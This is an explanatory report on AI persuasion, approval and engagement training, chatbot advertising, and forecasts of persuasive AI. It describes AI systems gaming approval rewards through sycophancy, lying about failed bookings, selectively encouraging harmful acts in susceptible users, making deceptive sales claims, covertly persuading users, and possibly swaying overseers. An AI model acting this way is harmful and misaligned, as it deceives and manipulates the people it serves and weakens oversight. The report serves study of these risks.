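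Approval, engagement and sales all measure how someone reacted, not whether the reply was good for them. An answer that settles a question tends to end the conversation, so rewarding longer conversations favours replies that leave something open. Rewarding sales favours pitches that leave out a product's faults, because the system records the sale before the customer discovers them.

Developers usually combine several rewards, and the weights matter, as they do in a feed ranker's formula. A simple version with two rewards would be:

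reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose someone asks about investing their savings in a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.7 for quality and would get a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and would get one from 80%. If the thumbs-up rate has a weight, w, of 0.2 and quality has the remaining 0.8, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.64. If the developer raises w to 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.66, and training will produce more flattery even though nobody asked for it.

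### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. (The *Levers* experiments used the March 2025 version.) The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

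The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

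OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded.

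OpenAI's update is the clearest public case of approval training going wrong with real users, but the company did not report how much the update changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues studied how far training on approval could go. They used small open models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each round of conversations. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected problems:

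| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and hopes for support | Encourage them |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| The chatbot's booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

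The original Llama model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

In the first situation, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

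An invented example shows why training on approval favours a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Frank advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. A chatbot that is frank with everyone gets 692 thumbs-ups, one that encourages everyone gets 116, and one that encourages only the susceptible users gets 704. The gain is small, but nothing in the reward offsets it. A developer who looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

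This kind of targeting is harder to learn from paid raters than from users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, while a user's messages can reveal a great deal about them.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often worked better. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

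Standard tests often missed these changes too. The version that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The added safety examples improved some of the harmful models' scores on these tests without fixing their behaviour.

These experiments show what a model can learn in training if some users are susceptible, but they don't measure how common such users are. The simulated users followed the researchers' prompts, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second situation in the table was unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also tried rewarding longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than before.

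### Competing for customers, voters and followers

A model can also become less honest when it is rewarded for winning over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on two messages and chose a favourite.

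The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to imitate the winning messages. They also trained a second version of each to predict the audience's comments as well, which usually brought slightly larger gains. The table shows results for the second version. The win rate is how often the trained model beat the same model before training, so 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o judged whether the messages were misleading.

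| Task and model | Win rate | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
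| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that, after training, both models used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in posts.

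In their best-known result, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures make the trade-off look larger than it was. The 6.3% means that Llama won 56.3% of its contests, not that it sold 6.3% more products. It also comes from the simpler version of the training, in which deception rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the other version and amounts to about three more misleading pitches among roughly 1,000. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, so training for engagement does not always make a model less accurate.

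The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not catch invented details. Real customers can return a case that turns out not to be silicone, and rivals can point out a candidate's false claims. Training on sales minus returns might therefore produce fewer false claims than this experiment did.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal was real, though the participants didn't actually buy anything.

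### Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking

The best evidence from real users on training for engagement comes from Chai Research, which runs chatbots for social conversation. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies, a method similar to the best-of-k selection in the *Levers* experiments.

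In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made the average conversation up to 70% longer. For GPT-J, a small open model, this corresponded to an increase of more than 30% in retention, the share of users who keep coming back. For example, if 20 of every 100 new users returned without the method, more than 26 would return with it.

These effects are large, but they may be partly due to GPT-J's weakness, since a dull chatbot is easier to make more engaging. Neither measure shows whether people were better off. The selected replies may have been funnier or more sympathetic, or they may have made it harder for people to stop chatting.

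### Telling a chatbot to sell

A company can also give a chatbot a sales objective through its instructions. In the book-choosing experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 regular e-book readers used either a search page or one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books. It averages the share of each person's guesses that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

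| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversational format made little difference by itself, because a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not lead significantly more people to choose one than the search page did. More people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and all five models were similarly effective. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it also tried to hide that it was doing so. The warning and labels did not significantly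 reduce the number who chose a sponsored book.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. They wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on the others, and often described the alternatives flatly or added warnings about them. Treating the alternatives this way was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

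After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign of genuine conviction. But in every group, more than 60% took the dollar, even though the books cost between $3 and $10. Many participants may not have cared much which book they got, which would have made them easy to influence. Someone choosing a laptop or a pension would probably be more careful.

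The experiment could also understate what a commercial system would achieve. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would promote books that suit the customer, and they did not train the models on sales. The haggling experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that such training could help considerably, although that experiment involved only software.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports a smaller experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot that worked personalised advertising into its answers. Even when the chatbot disclosed the advertising, 49% of participants did not notice any advertisements. When it did not disclose the advertising, people found the answers containing it more credible and helpful than answers with no advertising.

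### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In October, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that ChatGPT Ads was available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it.

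ChatGPT's advertising business is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that revenue was running at $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, though the latest figure may be a seasonal peak. Google, by contrast, said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

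ChatGPT's advertisements work differently from the sales pitches in the book experiment. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that they never influence the chatbot's answers, carry a clear label and do not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system chooses them:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements.
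2. A language model with extra training interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other checks estimate each candidate's relevance and likely engagement, and apply the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's rules.
4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and at what price.
5. A separate model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer.

ChatGPT therefore combines a general-purpose assistant with a specialist advertising system, and OpenAI keeps the two separate. This is more like listing sponsored books first than having the chatbot argue for them. If the separation holds, the book experiment's 61% is a poor estimate of these advertisements' effect.

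However, OpenAI now collects the kind of data a company would need to train a chatbot to sell. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that advertisers can now pay per click and use a tracking tool that can record orders and new subscriptions on their websites. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses these signals to train the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders would struggle to check, as they would with feed rankers.

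In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in which people who click on an advertisement can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", which a business pays for. The nearest equivalent in the book experiment is the chatbot with a warning and labels, which got more than half of people to choose a sponsored book. Sponsored Agents may have less influence, because people who click on an advertisement know they are about to talk to a seller.

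### What could limit these pressures?

A company also has a reason not to let its chatbot flatter or mislead people, because users who stop trusting it may leave. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users complained about the GPT-4o update and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. These changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but its announcement does not show whether later models flatter people less.

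Reputation works best when users can see the problem. GPT-4o flattered people so openly that they shared their complaints. By contrast, when the chatbots steered people towards sponsored books, more than three-quarters of them did not notice. A chatbot that misled only 2% of its users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, might also attract few complaints, especially if those users liked its answers.

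People respond only mildly when they find out about hidden selling. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. In the *Ads that Talk Back* experiment, disclosure made people trust the chatbot less. These reactions give companies a reason to avoid advertising inside answers or, if they are less scrupulous, to hide it.

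OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertisements had not affected measures of user trust and that people rarely dismissed them, but it gave no figures. If the report is right, separate and clearly labelled advertisements may not reduce users' trust in a company much, so the company would have less need to put advertising in the chatbot's answers.

Economic theory suggests that the incentives are mixed. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a chatbot company that sells both advertising and subscriptions. Advertisements that distort product advice make the service less valuable to users, which limits the company's gain from those advertisements. But making a cheaper plan worse can also help the company, because subscribers to the most expensive plan will then pay more to keep it.

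Another possible remedy is to reward long-term satisfaction. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help when users notice the consequences of bad advice later. But retention may be a poor measure of satisfaction. Chai's method raised retention as well as conversation length, and people may keep returning to a chatbot because they depend on it. A developer could learn more by asking users a few weeks later whether they were glad they had followed the advice.

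Users can also protect themselves to some extent. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's message removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. The main exception was harmful sponsored products, where this kind of request did not apply. The study involved no real shoppers, and users would have to suspect a bias to think of asking.

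## Which systems have more influence outside the laboratory?

Feeds and advertising systems probably change more opinions than chatbots currently do, because they reach people who haven't asked to discuss anything. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. In the best field experiment on chatbots, eight weeks of covert arguing changed opinions only about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

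### Why the effect per conversation isn't enough

A persuasive conversation has no effect on people who never have it. The average change across a population is roughly:

average change = share reached × share who engage × effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign invites every voter to chat with an AI system, and 1% accept. In the comparison with expert human persuaders, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months. If the effect were the same here, the average voter would have moved by about 0.019 points (1% of 1.9) several months later.

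The table compares this with two other hypothetical cases. The feed's effect of 0.1 points and the 20% in the last row are invented.

| Hypothetical system | Share reached | Share who engage | Lasting effect | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that invites people to talk | 100% | 1% | 1.9 points | 0.019 points |
| Feed that everyone uses | 100% | 100% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Chatbot that people use daily for information | 100% | 20% | 1.9 points | 0.38 points |

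The feed's total effect on the population is five times that of the first chatbot, although its effect on each person is only a nineteenth as large. If chatbots became a daily source of information and a fifth of voters had persuasive conversations with them, the chatbot's total effect would be almost four times the feed's. With these figures, the two total effects are equal when about 5% of people have such conversations.

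The last row also assumes that the chatbots all argue for the same side. If rival companies' chatbots pushed people in opposite directions, much of the effect would cancel out.

### How many people accept an invitation?

Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports a widely circulated figure for willingness to engage. According to the summary, Yale researchers advertised to 8,000 people on Facebook, offering a dollar for a political chat with an AI system, and only 73 exchanged at least two messages with it.

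The original result comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), in which Chen, Kalla and colleagues showed an advertisement to 8,253 users of Meta's platforms. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. Many of the other 99% may have scrolled past without reading the offer, rather than refused it. The figure measures how many people an advertisement can bring into a political chat, which may be very different from how many would discuss politics with a chatbot they already use.

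Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of finding people to persuade, compared with $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites this estimate as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become.

However, the comparison's assumptions strongly favour the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, the video's long-term effect of 5 percentage points would shrink to 0.7 points, and at 5 cents per showing, each persuaded voter would cost about $7.

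Campaigns that send text messages have had response rates similar to the one on Meta. A person usually writes the first text, and a language model takes over if the voter replies. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells this service, says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

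Tadepalli cites a CBS News report on a campaign that did worse. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. These figures come from firms and campaigns that define a conversation differently, and none of them measures whether anyone changed their mind.

### Covert persuasion by a chatbot people already use

Users of a popular chatbot start the conversations themselves, so the company that runs it doesn't need to recruit anyone. The company could instruct the chatbot to covertly argue for a political position. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work.

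Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but at the end each member had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

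The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this corresponds to a change in support of about 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot, which could easily be chance, and about 21 points for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income.

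Lack of exposure explains less of the gap than it might seem, though. Using the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on people who heard the argument because of the covert instructions:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who were exposed accounts for a factor of about five.

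The covert arguments may have been too brief to persuade people. Sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Some of the covert arguments' effect had probably also faded by the final survey, whereas the open conversation took place during that survey. The two models that ran the service, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could persuade people in open conversations, where they shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate survey experiment.

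More exposure might not have helped much either. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They did not use it significantly less during the experiment, so it is unclear how many customers a company would lose.

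The experiment could overstate or understate what a company could achieve. Many people have no firm opinion on basic income, and the subject fits into conversations about jobs and money, so influencing people on a more contested issue would probably be harder. But Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the models restrained instructions and did not train them to persuade. A company could also use a hybrid trained to spot openings and argue more effectively, though stronger arguments would be easier to notice. In May 2025, xAI's Grok quickly made news when it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

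### Everyday use for news and voting advice

People can also ask a chatbot about politics themselves, so the chatbot doesn't need to find a way to raise the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

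These are shares of conversations rather than of people. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who had ten conversations a week would have two or three about elections each year, but a minority of users probably have most of the election conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the conversation was about judicial races or ballot measures.

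Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. That may be true of a presidential race, but a voter who asks about an obscure judge probably has no strong opinion yet and may not have another source readily available.

In May 2026, chatbots were still a minor source of political information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a survey that month of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 53% for social media and 68% for news articles. There are signs that this is changing. In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), a specialist who studies chatbots' answers for campaigns says that voters used to ask canvassers about viral posts and now tell them what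 ChatGPT said.

A chatbot that people consult voluntarily can have an effect without arguing for a side. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which researchers offered nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 a chatbot that discussed the parties' positions on issues the voters cared about. The researchers found large effects on knowledge. Changes in knowledge may later affect how people vote, but persuasion experiments measure shifts in opinion instead.

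Parties are also trying to influence what ordinary chatbots tell people. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message than of the Democrats'. The study suggests that chatbots describe a party's message more clearly when its campaign material, official records and press coverage frame an issue the same way. A party could therefore gain influence through a chatbot without the developer's help. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but say it could have larger effects than their covert instructions did.

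### Why haven't large effects appeared?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in the world as it does in experiments, we should see its effects by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, so there was no late swing towards the party that used AI most.

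This is weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation, and experiments on conversation don't predict how well an advertisement will work. Many other things also affect election results. If AI had gained Republicans half a point while something else lost them several, the result would have looked much the same.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on them described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operators have strong motives and few scruples, so their failure suggests that fluent text does little for an account with no audience. However, the report is from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI caught.

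Simon offers an explanation that is consistent with the experiments. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views* reports that the *Levers* researchers have said much the same.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than success in debate, including capturing attention, building relationships and shaping the views of large groups, so this estimate does not necessarily conflict with the finding that AI systems beat champion debaters. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in artificial settings.

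For Simon, the struggle for attention limits what a persuasive system can achieve. Linch's definition of persuasiveness includes the ability to get attention, so a system that can't get it is less persuasive, just as a salesperson who can't get through the door is bad at selling. If attention is only an external obstacle, a chatbot with a large audience could become influential without any improvement in the model, whereas if getting attention is a skill, better models might overcome the obstacle themselves.

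There are several reasons not to conclude from the missing effects that chatbots are weak persuaders:

- **Covert use is hard to measure.** Firms that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public. A successful influence operation would also try to avoid detection, so public reports may mostly describe the unsuccessful ones.
- **Adoption is recent.** Convos, another texting firm, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100 when NPR interviewed its chief executive in mid-2026. It had also taken part in a campaign before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, described in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Wisconsin voters conversed with an AI chatbot*.
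- **Tests may understate ability.** Ethical rules limit how far researchers can let a model lie or exploit people, but a malicious user would have no such limits.

Linch's main example of the last problem is a covert study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts there, which posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In an OpenAI test based on the same forum, contractors who rated GPT-4o's arguments had placed it at about the 78th percentile.

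These percentiles aren't directly comparable, because one measures changed minds and the other measures raters' opinions of the arguments. The forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to compete for attention in the usual way. The study still suggests that a model can be highly persuasive outside a paid survey when it has a willing audience and is free to deceive.

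### How feeds and advertising systems compare

Feeds and advertising systems already have an audience, so people see political posts without asking for them. The closest comparison of effects comes from two separate field experiments. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations when people switched to X's ranked feed for seven weeks, which is about three and a half times the covert chatbot's effect over eight weeks.

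We should be careful with this comparison because the feed result comes from one small group of X users, and turning ranking off had no comparable effect. The chatbot also raised only one policy, briefly and in few conversations, whereas the feed could show people political posts every day. This makes the comparison better evidence about the advantage of constant exposure than about which kind of system argues more effectively.

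In advertising, the chatbot would persuade more people than the video only under the most pessimistic assumption about how much of the video's effect persists outside a survey. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month-long YouTube campaign could reach 42 million people. It would persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the survey effect persisted, and about 294,000 if 14% did. Showing the Meta invitation to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, assuming the chatbot kept its full effect.

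A campaign can combine a chatbot with a specialist system. Chen and colleagues used Meta's advertising system to recruit participants for their chatbot, which had no audience of its own. If an advertising system learned which people were likely to reply and be persuaded, it could raise the share who engage without any change to the chatbot.

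## Will dangerous social capability come from generality or specialisation?

Some forecasters expect AI to become dangerously persuasive early, through systems built for that purpose. Others expect social skill to improve along with general ability. Published results fit neither view completely. General-purpose models have become strong persuaders without special training, but a little extra training can sometimes make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. Whether danger is more likely to come from general ability or specialisation also depends on the kind of danger.

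### What would make social capability dangerous?

Researchers worry about at least four outcomes. A campaign or government could use AI to shift the opinions of millions of people. Criminals could use it to run scams. People could come to depend on a chatbot for company or advice. An AI system could also sway the people who are supposed to oversee it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortage of human workers has always held back scams and coercive influence campaigns, and that AI could remove this limit.

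These outcomes require different levels of skill. To change an election, a system has to persuade many ordinary people who aren't looking for advice, but a fraudster needs only a few victims. If a scam reaches 10 million people and 0.01% of them pay, it has 1,000 victims.

An AI system might need to persuade an overseer only once. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. In practice, a failed attempt might put the overseer on guard, making later attempts less likely to succeed. People could also come to depend on an AI system without it winning any argument. Drexler (2019) warned in *Reframing Superintelligence* that there would be enormous scope for AI systems "to please the people they harm".

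### The case for early specialisation

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Persuasion Tools* that persuasion does not require human-level general intelligence, so AI could improve at it well before reaching that level. His examples include chatbots, feeds that select people's news, and "coaches" that suggest what to say to a particular person. Many persuasive strategies work only after a lot of refinement, and a company with records of millions of conversations could refine them far more than any human could.

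He expected progress to be slow and gradual, and defences to improve too, but thought that even small gains could matter. Suppose each person who hears a slogan passes it on to one new person on average, so the number of new listeners stays the same each round. If a tool raised that average by 10%, then after 20 rounds the slogan would be reaching 6.7 times as many new people per round, assuming it had not started to run out of new listeners.

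Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave two main reasons to expect persuasion early. A system can try to change someone's mind in minutes and learn quickly whether it worked, whereas running a company involves plans that take months or years. There is also a lot of money in it, since advertising alone is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Barnes defined three capabilities and estimated the chance that each would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of effort on top of general progress:

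| Capability | What would happen to about half of the people who used it | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They would trust the AI more than other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it might be lying | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it would influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | They would prefer its advice to their friends' and let it filter the information they receive | 30% |

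Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", and all three are below 50%. Barnes also considered persuasion perhaps a tenth as large a threat as other ways AI could escape human control.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Sam Altman's, from an October 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes. Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He was predicting timing, and did not say that the persuader would be a specialist.

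Altman's later comments suggest a different route, in which the persuader is a general-purpose chatbot. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from its users, the model might subtly convince them of something without anyone intending it.

### The case for general ability

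Persuasion draws on many other skills. A persuader has to know the subject, understand what the listener has said and work out which objection matters most. If general training improves all of these, it should improve persuasion too. Elon Musk seems to expect powerful persuasion to arrive with very general systems. In an October 2026 post, he predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overwhelm many people.

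People who hold this view can cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and general methods that use far more computation overtake these systems. In chess, for example, many researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes similar reversals in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

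The *Levers* experiments provide a small example from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested prompts based on established techniques, including moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on empathetic conversation. Both did significantly worse than a prompt telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But the most successful prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, was also based on a human idea about persuasion.

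Sutton's argument favours general methods, but a general method can produce a very narrow system. This makes it a problem to use the argument to predict that general-purpose models will win. A program that learns Go by playing millions of games against itself can only play Go. An advertising company that trains a model on billions of clicks, without any theory of why people click, is also following Sutton's advice. His argument counts against hand-written persuasion techniques, but not against specialist systems that learn from data.

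The evidence on scale is also mixed. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, making it larger may not make a single message much more persuasive. The *Levers* experiments found a steadier benefit from size in conversations.

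### A general model with cheap extra training

A third view is that general training produces most of the capability and a relatively small amount of specialisation adds the rest. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, comes close to this view, concluding that larger models are more persuasive up to a point, after which training data and fine-tuning may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the *Levers* experiments. Barnes' forecast also partly fits this view, because it assumes that the $100 million would build on general progress.

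Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each focused on a task, instead of one all-purpose agent. Some of these services would develop new ones, so a general capability for AI research could produce a specialist persuader on demand. OpenAI's advertising system closely resembles this arrangement, with separate components for finding, ranking and introducing advertisements. But Drexler wrote before large language models became widely useful, and a single model can now translate, write code and argue about pensions. Companies still adapt these models to particular jobs, but they don't have to build a new system for each one.

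### How well do the predictions fit the results?

The three views rarely come with precise predictions, but their premises imply roughly the following:

| | Early specialisation | General ability | General model plus cheap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained models | Beat larger general-purpose models | Fall behind as general-purpose models improve | Match somewhat larger or older models |
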